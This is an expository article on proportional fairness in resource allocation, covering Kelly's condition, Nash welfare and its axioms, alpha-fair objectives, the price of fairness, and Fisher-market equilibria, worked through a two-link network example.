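# Proportional fairness in multi-agent resource allocation and learning

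## What proportional fairness requires

Proportional fairness is a criterion for dividing something scarce among several parties. An allocation is proportionally fair if no available alternative would make the parties' percentage gains add up to more than their percentage losses. The criterion comes from network engineering, where it was used to set how fast each connection may send data over shared links. Economists and computer scientists have since applied it to dividing goods, voting, public budgets, and groups of learning agents. It is a compromise between two simpler rules, maximising the parties' total and favouring whoever has least.

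### Agents, allocations and two simpler rules

The parties are called *agents*, and they may be people, firms, data connections or pieces of software. An *allocation* is one complete way of dividing the resource among them, and it is *feasible* if there is enough of the resource to carry it out. An agent's *utility* is a number that measures how much that agent gets from an allocation, relative to a stated *zero point*, the outcome that counts as utility 0. Getting nothing is a common zero point.

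An example is a network with two links, each of capacity 1. One long flow of data crosses both links, and each link also carries a short flow of its own. Each flow is an agent whose utility is its rate. The only constraint is that the rates of the long flow and the short flow on each link cannot add up to more than 1.

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible alternative makes some agent better off without making another worse off. In this network, that means both links are full, so if the long flow has rate a, each short flow has rate 1 − a. Any a from 0 to 1 meets this condition, so Pareto efficiency rules out wasted capacity but doesn't determine how to divide capacity between the long flow and the short ones.

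The *utilitarian allocation* maximizes the sum of utilities. Here the sum is a + 2(1 − a) = 2 − a, which is largest at a = 0, so the long flow gets a rate of 0 and each short flow gets a rate of 1. The long flow gets nothing because each unit of rate it receives takes one unit from each of the two short flows.

The *max-min fair allocation* raises the worst-off agent as far as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, describes how to find it by water-filling. This procedure starts every rate at zero and raises them all together. When a link fills up, it freezes the flows that use that link and keeps raising the rest. In the two-link network, both links fill when every flow reaches 1/2.

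The later steps matter when some links are more crowded than others. Le Boudec gives the example of a network with two 10 Mb/s links, where one long flow crosses both links, one short flow uses only the first, and nine short flows use only the second. All rates rise together until they reach 1 Mb/s, when the second link is full and the first still has 8 Mb/s idle. Max-min fairness gives this idle capacity to the short flow on the first link, the only flow that can use it. Its rate rises to 9 Mb/s while the others stay at 1 Mb/s.

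Max-min fairness ignores how much others lose when the worst-off gain. In the two-link network, it raises the long flow from 1/3 to 1/2 even though each short flow loses as much as the long flow gains.

### Kelly's condition

Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician, proposed a different standard in 1997, in work on charging for and controlling network traffic. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, trace the criterion to that work, and Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, tied it to prices for capacity. Write uᵢ(x) for agent i's utility under allocation x. Then x is a *proportionally fair allocation* if it is feasible and, for every feasible alternative y,

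Σᵢ [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)] / uᵢ(x) ≤ 0.

An allocation x is proportionally fair if, for every alternative y, the agents' relative changes in utility from switching to y sum to zero or less. An agent's relative change is its new utility minus its old utility, divided by the old. Since each term equals uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x) − 1, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the ratios of new to old utility sum to at most n, the number of agents. Cookson and colleagues divide this second form by n, which requires the average ratio to be at most 1.

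Dividing by the old utility protects agents who have little. An agent with utility 0.1 who gains 0.1 contributes +1 to the sum, while an agent with utility 10 who loses 0.1 contributes only −0.01. If an agent has utility 0 and some alternative would give it more, its relative gain is infinite. The utilitarian allocation of the two-link network is not proportionally fair for this reason.

The max-min allocation gives every flow 1/2. Switching to 1/3 for the long flow and 2/3 for each short one would reduce the long flow's allocation by a third and increase each short flow's by a third. The relative changes sum to −1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = +1/3, which is positive, so the max-min allocation is not proportionally fair.

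In the reverse direction, the absolute changes are the same size, but the proportional changes differ because the starting points differ. The long flow gains 50% as it goes from 1/3 to 1/2, while each short flow loses 25% as it goes from 2/3 to 1/2. The sum is 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which passes the test.

One failed comparison is enough to reject an allocation, but one passed comparison does not establish that an allocation is fair, since the condition covers every alternative. For this network a short calculation deals with them all. Let the alternative rates be y₀ for the long flow and y₁ and y₂ for the short ones. Divided by the current rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, they add up to

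3y₀ + 1.5y₁ + 1.5y₂ = 1.5(y₀ + y₁) + 1.5(y₀ + y₂).

Each bracket is the load on one link, so neither can exceed 1, and the whole expression is at most 3. Subtracting 1 for each of the three agents gives the sum of the relative changes, which is therefore at most 0, so the allocation 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 is proportionally fair.

The long flow gets half the rate of a short one but uses two links instead of one, so each of the three flows occupies 2/3 of a link in total. In Le Boudec's longer version, with four links of capacity c, the long flow gets c/5 and each of the four short flows gets 4c/5, whereas max-min fairness would give every flow c/2. The difference is smaller in the network with nine short flows on the second link, where maximising the sum of logarithms (a method explained below) gives the long flow about 0.91 Mb/s, compared with 1 Mb/s under max-min fairness.

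Kelly's condition applies to the sum of the agents' percentage changes, so total percentage losses must be at least as large as total percentage gains. With two agents, this means that if one gains, the other must lose at least as large a percentage. With three or more, the loss can be spread across several agents. When the long flow gains 50% in the example above, two others lose 25% each. The sum can also be well below zero, as when an alternative cuts one agent's share and nobody else benefits.

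The sum in the definition can be zero, so two published descriptions of it as negative are slightly inaccurate. Le Boudec writes that any change must have "a negative average change", and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which adopts Kelly's definition for learning agents, also calls the sum negative. Both print the formula correctly, with "less than or equal to". The distinction matters because every alternative that fills both links in the two-link network has a sum of exactly zero.

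### Why the same allocation maximises a product

Kelly's condition lets us check a candidate allocation but gives little help in finding one. To find one, we can use an equivalent definition, in which the proportionally fair allocation is the feasible allocation that maximises Σᵢ ln uᵢ(x), the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. This sum is the logarithm of the product of the utilities, so the same allocation also maximises the product and its n-th root, the geometric mean, which is called *Nash welfare*. (Cookson and colleagues use that name for the product itself, which has the same maximiser.) John Nash derived the product from axioms about bargaining decades before Kelly's work.

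The equivalence requires the set of achievable utility vectors to be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable vectors is also achievable. It also requires a feasible allocation that gives every agent positive utility. If the set is also closed and bounded, a maximum exists. The two-link network meets all these conditions.

Suppose first that x is proportionally fair, and let y be any other feasible allocation. For every positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x) and add over the agents:

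Σᵢ ln uᵢ(y) − Σᵢ ln uᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ [uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x) − 1] ≤ 0.

The last step is Kelly's condition itself. So no alternative has a larger sum of logarithms than x. (If y gives some agent zero, its sum of logarithms is minus infinity and there is nothing to prove.)

For the converse, suppose that x has the largest sum of logarithms. Every utility under x is then positive, since otherwise the sum would be minus infinity and an allocation that gives everyone something would beat it. Pick any feasible y and move a small fraction s of the way from x towards y. By convexity the utilities uᵢ(x) + s[uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)] are achievable, so the sum of logarithms cannot have gone up. Divide the change in that sum by s and let s shrink to zero. The derivative of ln u is 1/u, so what remains is

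Σᵢ [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)] / uᵢ(x) ≤ 0,

and that is Kelly's condition again. The relative changes are the slope of the sum of logarithms in the direction of y. At a maximum, no direction slopes upwards. The argument also works for agents with diminishing returns, whose utility from a mixture of two allocations is at least the mixture of their utilities.

Each agent gets the same utility in every proportionally fair allocation. To see why, suppose x is proportionally fair and y gives at least one agent a different utility. The inequality ln t ≤ t − 1 is strict for that agent, so y has a strictly smaller sum of log utilities than x. If y were also proportionally fair, x would have a strictly smaller sum than y by the same argument, which is impossible. The allocation itself may not be unique. For example, if two agents value apples and pears equally and there is one kilogram of each, either agent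 can get the apples while the other gets the pears.

When both links in the two-link network are full, the utilities are a, 1 − a and 1 − a, so the proportionally fair allocation maximises ln a + 2 ln(1 − a). The derivative, 1/a − 2/(1 − a), is zero at a = 1/3.

Only the proof of the converse used convexity. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, proved the other results without assumptions about the set of utilities. If a proportionally fair solution exists, its utilities are unique and it maximises their product. But a finite list of options may not include a proportionally fair one, even though some option always has the largest product.

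Allowing lotteries, or equivalently sharing time between options, is one way to restore convexity. Cookson and colleagues work in this setting, with agents who care about their expected utility. Lotteries also make proportional fairness easier to check, because the sum of relative changes is then linear in the alternative, so it is enough to test each pure option. The two-link allocation can be read as time sharing, with the long flow using the network alone for a third of the time and the two short flows running for the other two thirds. For either of these pure options, the ratios of new to old utility sum to 3y₀ + 1.5y₁ + 1.5y₂ = 3, which is exactly the limit. In general, every option that a proportionally fair lottery uses reaches the limit exactly, and no other option exceeds it.

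All of this concerns things that agents want. The equivalence does not hold for burdens, such as chores. Cookson and colleagues recount that market equilibria with equal budgets coincide with the maximisers of the product when agents divide goods, but are only critical points of the product when agents divide chores, and that several equilibria with different costs can then coexist.

### Measuring the distance from proportional fairness

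The *largest total proportional gain* of an allocation x measures how badly x fails Kelly's test. It is the greatest sum of relative utility changes that moving from x to a feasible alternative can produce. It is never negative, because staying at x gives a sum of zero, and it equals zero exactly when x is proportionally fair.

For the max-min allocation of the two-link network, the relative change in each rate is 2yᵢ − 1, where yᵢ is the new rate, so the changes sum to 2(y₀ + y₁ + y₂) − 3. The network can carry a total rate of at most 2, so the largest total proportional gain is 1.

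| Allocation | Long flow | Each short flow | Sum of rates | Product of rates | Largest total proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Proportionally fair | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 0 |
| Max-min fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1 |

Moving from the max-min allocation to the utilitarian one gives the largest sum of relative changes, 1, while moving to the proportionally fair allocation gives only 1/3. A positive sum correctly shows that an allocation is not proportionally fair, but the alternative with the largest sum can be a poor choice. Here, that alternative gives the long flow nothing, so the relative gain from moving back is infinite. Relative changes do not rank allocations, since a move and its reverse can both have positive sums. The sum of logarithms does rank them, so it is the quantity to maximize.

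Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, measure the same distance by the largest average ratio of new to old utility, r. The largest total proportional gain is then n(r − 1). They use r to bound the loss of Nash welfare. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so no alternative can have more than r times the Nash welfare of x. This bound can be loose. For the max-min allocation, r is 4/3, which allows for an improvement of up to 33%, but the largest possible improvement is about 6%.

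They apply the measure to voting rules that use only each voter's ranking of the options, not the underlying utilities. In one example with three voters and three options, they take a lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its largest total proportional gain is 2/3 under one set of utilities consistent with the rankings and 10/3 under another, so an allocation's distance from proportional fairness is uncertain when the utilities are. Changing the probabilities to about 0.586, 0.414 and 0 lowers the worst case to about 1.41, and no lottery does better on those rankings. For m options, they proved that some lottery always keeps the average ratio within a constant multiple of log m, and that no rule based on rankings alone can guarantee slower growth.

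### Proportionality is a different and weaker idea

Proportional fairness is easily confused with *proportionality*, an older criterion from fair division. An allocation satisfies proportionality if each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the total by that agent's own valuation. *Harm Ratio* (2024) extends this criterion beyond dividing goods by requiring that each agent get at least 1/n of the most it could get under any outcome.

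Proportionality sets a minimum utility for each agent separately and does not compare gains and losses between agents. Suppose two people divide a field, and one cares only about the northern half while the other cares only about the southern half. If they split each half down the middle, each person gets half of the total value by their own valuation, so proportionality holds. Giving each person the half they want would double both utilities. The relative changes sum to 2, so the original split is far from proportionally fair, and it is also not Pareto efficient.

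Conversely, a proportionally fair allocation gives each of the n agents at least 1/n of the best utility it could get. For any alternative allocation, the ratios of new to old utility sum to at most n. None of the ratios is negative, so no single ratio can exceed n. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) states this guarantee for divisible items, where the best an agent could get is all the items. In the two-link network, the long flow could have a rate of 1 if it were alone, and it gets 1/3, exactly the guaranteed minimum.

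The same inequality limits how much of the total utility is lost. Nicosia and colleagues showed that a proportionally fair solution for k agents loses at most a fraction (k − 1)/k of the largest possible sum of utilities. For three agents, this bound allows a loss of two thirds, but the actual loss in the two-link network is one sixth, compared with a quarter for the max-min allocation.

Proportional fairness also gives a stronger guarantee that covers groups. An allocation is in the *core* if no group of agents, given a share of the resource in proportion to its size, could make some of its members better off and none worse off. *Harm Ratio* explains that proportionally fair outcomes are in the core, and that outcomes in the core satisfy proportionality. A max-min fair allocation can satisfy proportionality and still be outside the core. With all three flows at 1/2, each has more than a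 third of its best possible rate. But the two short flows are two thirds of the agents, and if they had the network to themselves for two thirds of the time, each would average 2/3 instead of 1/2.

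## Choosing utilities, zero points and weights

Kelly's condition takes the agents' utilities as given. Before computing an allocation, someone has to decide what each utility measures, which outcome counts as zero, and whether all agents count equally. These decisions can change the allocation more than switching from proportional to max-min fairness.

### The unit is free, the curve is not

Multiplying one agent's utility by a positive constant k does not change the proportionally fair allocation, so nobody has to decide how many units of one agent's utility equal one unit of another's. In Kelly's condition, k appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that agent's term and cancels. In the sum of logarithms, ln(ku) = ln k + ln u, so every allocation's score changes by the same amount.

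The utilitarian and max-min rules do need an exchange rate between agents' utilities. Suppose two agents share one unit of a good and value it linearly, but the second agent's utility scale uses numbers four times as large. The utilitarian rule then gives the second agent everything, and max-min fairness gives it only a fifth. Proportional fairness gives it half, whatever the scale.

The unit of an agent's utility can be chosen freely, but the shape of the utility function affects the allocation. If the first agent's utility is the square root of its share x, its logarithm is ½ ln x, half what it was before, and the agent gets a third of the good instead of half. With diminishing returns, each increase in the share brings a smaller percentage gain in utility, so the agent receives less. The allocation therefore depends on whether utility means the amount an agent receives or its satisfaction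 with that amount. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks* (Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg, 2000) uses the amount, because network designers can measure a connection's rate but know users' utility functions only qualitatively. Nash's theory uses satisfaction and derives each agent's utility function from its choices among lotteries, which determine the function's shape but not its unit or zero point.

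### Where zero lies

Adding a constant to an agent's utility changes the allocation. In Kelly's condition, the constant cancels in the numerator, which is a difference of utilities, but stays in the denominator, so a positive constant makes the same absolute gain a smaller percentage gain.

Two agents share one unit of a good and value it linearly. If each has zero utility when it receives nothing, maximizing the product of their utilities gives each 0.5. If the second agent already owns 0.5 of the same good and its utility includes that holding, the product is x(1.5 − x), where x is the amount the first agent receives. This is largest at x = 0.75, so the second agent receives 0.25 and both end up holding 0.75. If the second agent already owned a full unit, it would receive nothing.

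A guaranteed minimum has the opposite effect. Yaïche and colleagues set each connection's zero point at the minimum rate the network has promised it, so they maximise the product of the rates above those minimums. If the second agent is promised 0.5 of the shared unit, the product is x(0.5 − x), where x is the first agent's share, and the first agent gets only 0.25.

| What counts as zero for the second agent | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
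|---|---|---|
| Getting none of the unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Getting none of the unit and not having its own 0.5 either | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Getting only the promised 0.5 of the unit | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The same promise could instead be a constraint, with the zero point still at getting nothing. It would then have no effect, because the equal split already satisfies it. As the zero point, the promise does more than set a minimum, because the agents start from it and divide whatever is left.

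The right zero point depends on what happens if the agents don't agree. If they can walk away, the natural choice is the outcome without agreement, since no agent would accept less. Any utility an agent has with or without an agreement then cancels out, so the second agent's private 0.5 doesn't affect the allocation. But an agent with a strong fallback gets more, regardless of how it got that fallback. When a planner divides a public resource and nobody can walk away, getting nothing is easier to defend as the zero point.

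### Two sets of axioms

The case for maximising a product rests on axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), considered two agents facing a convex set of possible utility pairs and a status quo, which is what they get if they fail to agree. He looked for a rule that picks one point from every such problem and meets four conditions:

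- Pareto efficiency: the rule always picks a Pareto efficient point.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of an agent's utility, with the status quo moving along, does not change the outcome.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both agents' positions, they get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the rule still chooses it.

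The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to maximise the product of the agents' gains over the status quo. In *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, Massoulié (2007) credits the extension to any number of network users to Stefanescu and Stefanescu. He also notes that the axioms lead to unweighted proportional fairness of rates only if utility is linear in the rate. Mazumdar and colleagues proposed Nash's solution for data networks in 1991, several years before Kelly's work.

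Kelly's condition gives a short proof. We set the status quo at zero, take the point with the largest product, and rescale each agent's utility to equal 1 there. By Kelly's condition, no feasible utilities then sum to more than n. We enlarge the feasible set to include every list of non-negative utilities with a sum of at most n. This larger problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto efficiency the rule must give everyone 1. Returning to the original set removes only options the rule did not choose, so by independence its choice is unchanged. By scale invariance, we can then undo the rescaling.

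Scale invariance and independence are the axioms that constrain the rule most. Symmetry only makes the agents count equally, and Pareto efficiency is nearly redundant. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that an axiom of individual rationality, which requires every agent to do better than the status quo, can replace it. The reason is easiest to see when agents can throw utility away. Suppose a rule picked y although some feasible z was better for one agent and worse for none. Shrinking the agents' scales so that z moves to y gives a set that lies inside the old one and still contains y, so independence requires the rule to pick y again. But scale invariance requires it to pick the shrunken image of y, which is lower for at least one agent, so the rule cannot satisfy both axioms.

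Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, reached the same product by ranking all outcomes instead of choosing one. They measured utilities from an origin, one of the worst states imaginable for everybody, rather than from a fallback in negotiations. They assumed Pareto efficiency, anonymity (swapping the agents' names makes no difference), continuity, and a form of independence. Under this independence condition, society's ranking of two options can depend only on how each individual ranks those options, the origin and lotteries among them. These individual rankings determine everything about a person's utility above the origin except its unit, so the independence condition includes scale invariance.

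The argument again relies mostly on that invariance, as a case with two agents shows. By anonymity, the utilities (1, t) and (t, 1) rank equally. Multiplying the first agent's utilities by a and the second's by b cannot affect the ranking, so (a, bt) ranks equally with (at, b). Multiplying one agent's utility by t therefore exactly offsets dividing the other's by t, so outcomes with equal products rank equally. Pareto efficiency then ranks larger products above smaller ones.

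### Objections to the axioms

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most criticism. Suppose two agents can divide one unit in any way, and Nash's solution gives each half. If we then learn that the second agent cannot use more than half, the solution is still an equal split, although the second agent now gets all it can use and the first gets only half of what it could use.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom, which roughly requires that an agent not lose when its opportunities expand. Their solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, and makes that fraction as large as is feasible. In the example, the first agent gets 2/3 and the second 1/3.

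Nash's solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose the best available utility pairs lie on straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and from there to (1, 0). The solution gives both agents 0.75, where the product of their utilities is largest. Suppose new options then move this boundary out to the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). Whatever the first agent gets, the second can get at least as much as before. But the product is now largest at (1, 0.7), so the second agent's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both agents' utilities from 0.75 to about 0.77.

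One objection to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that it makes the outcome depend on extreme options that nobody would choose, since it uses the most each agent could get. Someone then has to decide which extremes are really available, and an agent can benefit from having its own extreme counted. With more than two agents, the solution can also be Pareto inefficient. Cao, Ding and Granot (2025), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, describe a repair by Imai, which coincides with max-min fairness whenever all agents have the same maximum. In that case, replacing independence with monotonicity leads back to a rule that ignores how much others lose. A milder option is to weaken independence. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, found that solutions satisfying a weak version and the other standard axioms still have a representation like Nash's.

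A drawback of scale invariance is that it makes proportional fairness insensitive to need. Suppose a donor kidney would give one patient 10 extra years of life in good health and another patient 2. Proportional fairness over lotteries gives each patient a one-half chance of getting the kidney, for an expected total of 6 years, whereas giving it to the first patient for certain would yield 10. The chances would still be equal if the second patient stood to gain only 0.1 years, because the rule doesn't compare units of utility across patients. Moulin's textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare* notes that proportional fairness, like the utilitarian and max-min rules, considers the utility from one allocation separately from the agent's other circumstances, so it can treat a rich claimant and a poor one alike.

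The usual defence is that agents' units of utility often can't be compared, so it helps to have a rule that doesn't require comparing them. This argument is persuasive for data connections or for people with different tastes, but much weaker for kidneys, where doctors do compare life-years across patients. A planner with a trustworthy comparison can include it through weights, or by counting what agents already own, as in the second row of the table above.

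A third objection is that zero utility carries an infinite penalty, so giving one agent a trace of utility can outweigh any gain to the rest. This effect is limited when resources are divisible, because a tiny share is enough to escape the infinite penalty. Beyond that, the rule gives an agent more only while its percentage gain exceeds the others' combined percentage losses. A more serious difficulty arises when some agent cannot get more than zero under any allocation. Every product of utilities is then zero, so the rule ranks all allocations equally. Yaïche and colleagues first remove the users who cannot exceed their guaranteed minimum, then maximise the product over the others. Some training methods instead add a small constant inside the logarithm, which makes the penalty finite but shifts the zero point. If the constant is fixed, the chosen allocation again depends on the units in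 which utility is measured.

### One parameter from the total to the worst-off

Someone who finds proportional fairness too generous to badly placed agents, or not generous enough, can move to a neighbouring objective. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat the design of an objective as a question of how to weigh those two aims. The standard family for doing so comes from Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*. An allocation is *alpha-fair* if it maximises Σᵢ wᵢ f(uᵢ), where the wᵢ are positive weights and

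f(u) = u^(1−α)/(1 − α) if α ≠ 1, and f(u) = ln u if α = 1.

The corresponding version of Kelly's condition divides each change by the old utility raised to the power α:

Σᵢ wᵢ [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)] / uᵢ(x)^α ≤ 0 for every feasible y.

With equal weights, α = 0 gives the utilitarian rule and α = 1 gives proportional fairness. As α increases, gains to agents with less utility count for more. If one agent has half the utility of another, an extra unit for the poorer agent counts 2^α times as much, which is the same at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. In the two-link network, the long flow's rate is 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)), which is 0.2 at α = 1/2, 1/3 at α = 1 and about 0.41 at α = 2.

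Mo and Walrand proved that the α-fair allocation approaches the max-min fair one as α grows. If a poorer agent has utility a and a richer one has b, an extra unit of utility for the poorer agent counts (b/a)^α times as much as one for the richer agent. This ratio grows without limit as α increases, so for large enough α, one poor agent's gain outweighs the losses of any fixed number of richer agents.

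They also showed that on a single link, every strictly concave increasing objective gives equal shares. The parameter matters only when serving some agents takes more resources than serving others, as with the long flow.

The choice of units affects the allocation unless α = 1. Multiplying an agent's utility by k has the same effect as multiplying its weight by k^(1−α), which equals 1 for every k only when α = 1. In the earlier example, where the second agent's utilities are four times as large, it gets 4/5 of the good at α = 1/2, half at α = 1 and 1/3 at α = 2. A scale with larger numbers helps an agent when α < 1 and hurts it when α > 1. Choosing any α other than 1 therefore requires a justification for how the agents' utilities are scaled relative to each other.

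### Weights as entitlements

With α = 1, the weighted objective is Σᵢ wᵢ ln uᵢ(x), so percentage changes in the utility of an agent with weight 2 count twice. Kelly explains this by splitting users. A user with weight 3 is replaced by three identical sub-users of weight 1, and it receives their combined share of the ordinary proportionally fair allocation. If the user's rate is x, each sub-user gets x/3, and their logarithms sum to 3 ln x − 3 ln 3. The last term is constant, so the split gives the same allocation as a weight of 3. Massoulié's network model applies this directly, with each class of connections weighted by the number of users in it.

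On a single link, shares are proportional to weights. Mo and Walrand tested this in a network simulator, where five connections with weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 : 9 shared a bottleneck. The throughputs were in the ratio of about 1 : 2.7 : 4.4 : 6.3 : 8.0, so throughput rose slightly less than in proportion to weight. With several links, rates are not generally proportional to weights. For example, doubling the long flow's weight in the two-link network raises its rate from 1/3 to 1/2, which is the max-min allocation.

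Weights are useful when agents have unequal claims, for instance because one represents more people or has paid more. With weights, the guarantee from the previous section becomes that an agent with weight w out of a total W gets at least w/W of the most it could get. The weighted solution satisfies all of Nash's four axioms except symmetry. A planner can express need or merit only through the weights, since changing the units of an agent's utility doesn't change the allocation.

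Under the sub-user interpretation, the allocation also depends on what counts as one agent. If one user opens three connections on a link and a rival opens one, the first user gets three quarters of the capacity, unless the allocator weights by user rather than by connection. The same question arises when a household or company could count as one agent or several.

### How much total utility fairness can cost

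In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) measured the loss from a fair allocation as the fraction by which its total utility falls below the maximum possible total. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, closed and bounded, and all n agents have the same maximum achievable utility, this loss is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

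Under these assumptions, the max-min bound is exact for every n, but Cao and colleagues showed that the proportional fairness bound is exact only when √n is a whole number. They also derived the exact worst case for every other n.

| Agents | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Max-min fairness, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
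| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

The two-link network's losses of 1/6 and 1/4 under the two rules are the largest possible for three agents with equal maximums.

Proportional fairness greatly reduces total utility only when agents differ widely in how much of the resource they need. With 100 agents, the worst case has ten who each need a tenth of the resource to reach utility 1 and ninety who each need all of it. The utilitarian allocation gives the whole resource to the first ten, for a total utility of 10. Proportional fairness gives every agent a hundredth of the resource, which yields 0.1 for each of the first ten and 0.01 for each of the others. The total is 1.9, a loss of 81%. Cao and colleagues cite a study of the US heart transplant system by Hasankhani and Khademi, who found a smaller loss under proportional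 fairness than under max-min fairness.

Assuming equal maximums is harmless if utilities only express each agent's preferences, because they can be rescaled to make the maximums equal. Rescaling is not harmless when the units have a meaning of their own, as with life-years, money or hours of delay. In the kidney example, the maximums are 10 and 2 and the lottery loses 40% of the total, the worst case that Cao and colleagues derived for two agents with those maximums. If each patient's utility were rescaled to a maximum of 1, every lottery would have the same total and the measured loss would be zero. The measured loss therefore depends on the units, although the proportionally fair lottery does not. Cao and colleagues found that the worst-case loss is greatest when one agent's maximum is far larger than all the others', and it then approaches (n − 1)/n, the general upper bound that Nicosia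 and colleagues proved.

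## Dividing divisible resources by optimisation and by prices

When resources are divisible and each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before, a planner who knows every agent's utility function can compute the proportionally fair allocation directly. Nobody knows all these functions in a large network, but prices on the scarce resources can lead agents to the same allocation, with each agent reacting only to the prices it faces.

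### The Eisenberg–Gale programme

Suppose n agents share m divisible resources, with one unit of each. Agent i values a whole unit of resource j at vᵢⱼ and receives the amount xᵢⱼ, so its utility is uᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ. The *Eisenberg–Gale programme* is to

maximise Σᵢ Bᵢ ln uᵢ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every resource j and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The positive numbers Bᵢ are weights. If they all equal 1, the solutions are the proportionally fair allocations. The programme comes from work on betting. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012) describes how Eisenberg and Gale used a model of a betting pool in 1959 to combine bettors' different beliefs about a race into one set of probabilities.

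To find the optimality conditions, attach a multiplier pⱼ ≥ 0 to the limit on each resource. Giving agent i slightly more of resource j raises the objective at the rate Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ, and uses up a resource worth pⱼ per unit. At an optimum this gain cannot exceed the cost. If the agent already receives some of the resource, the gain must equal the cost, since otherwise taking a little away would be an improvement. So

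Bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ ≤ pⱼ, with equality if xᵢⱼ > 0,

and pⱼ can be positive only if the agents use all of resource j. Because the objective is concave, any feasible allocation that meets these conditions is optimal.

The multipliers behave like prices. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) rearranges the inequality as vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ uᵢ/Bᵢ, where the left side is the value agent i gets per unit of money spent on resource j. Agent i receives only resources for which this ratio is highest. Multiplying the equality by xᵢⱼ and adding over the resources gives Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ = Bᵢ, so each agent's bundle costs exactly Bᵢ, which we can think of as its budget.

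*Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (Cole, Devanur and colleagues, 2016) defines a market equilibrium as one in which every agent gets the best bundle it can afford and every resource with a positive price sells out. The programme's optimality conditions imply both conditions. A theorem in *Matching Markets* (2021) states the converse, that every equilibrium of this market solves the programme. It also states that the equilibrium prices and utilities are unique, although several allocations may produce them. Economists call this a *Fisher market*, and with equal budgets the outcome is a *competitive equilibrium with equal incomes*. The money has no use outside the market, so a planner can hand out tokens or compute the result directly.

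Each multiplier is also a *shadow price*: it measures how much the objective would rise per extra unit of the resource.

Anyone who has the prices can check that an allocation x is proportionally fair without searching through alternatives. The method generalises the earlier calculation for the two-link network. With budgets of 1, the optimality condition is vᵢⱼ/uᵢ(x) ≤ pⱼ. For any feasible alternative y, it follows that

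Σᵢ uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x) ≤ Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ yᵢⱼ ≤ Σⱼ pⱼ = n.

The last step holds because the agents spend n in total and buy everything that has a price. This is the second form of Kelly's condition.

### Two agents and two resources

Suppose the first agent values two resources at (1, 1/2) and the second values them at (1, 1/4). Both prefer resource 1, but the first agent values resource 2 more than the second does, so a natural allocation to try gives the first agent all of resource 2 and splits resource 1. If the first agent gets a fraction a of resource 1, the product of utilities is (a + 1/2)(1 − a), which is largest at a = 1/4. Both utilities are then 0.75.

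Both agents buy resource 1, so its price must be 1/0.75 = 4/3 by either agent's condition. The first agent also buys resource 2, so the price of resource 2 must be 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. At these prices, the second agent would get 0.25/(2/3) = 0.375 of value per unit of money from resource 2, but gets 0.75 from resource 1. It therefore spends its whole budget on three quarters of resource 1. The first agent gets 0.75 per unit of money from either resource, and spends 1/3 on resource 1 and 2/3 on resource 2. All the conditions hold, so the guess was right.

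Splitting both resources equally would have given the agents 0.75 and 0.625. Proportional fairness also gives the first agent 0.75, so the second agent gets all the benefit of specialisation. The first agent's 0.75 is half of the 1.5 it could get from owning both resources, which is the minimum that proportional fairness guarantees with two agents.

### Why equal budgets rule out envy

An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent would prefer another agent's bundle to its own. Allocation by prices is envy-free when budgets are equal, because each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle but chose its own. In the example, the first agent values the second's bundle at 0.75, the same as its own, and the second values the first's at only 0.5.

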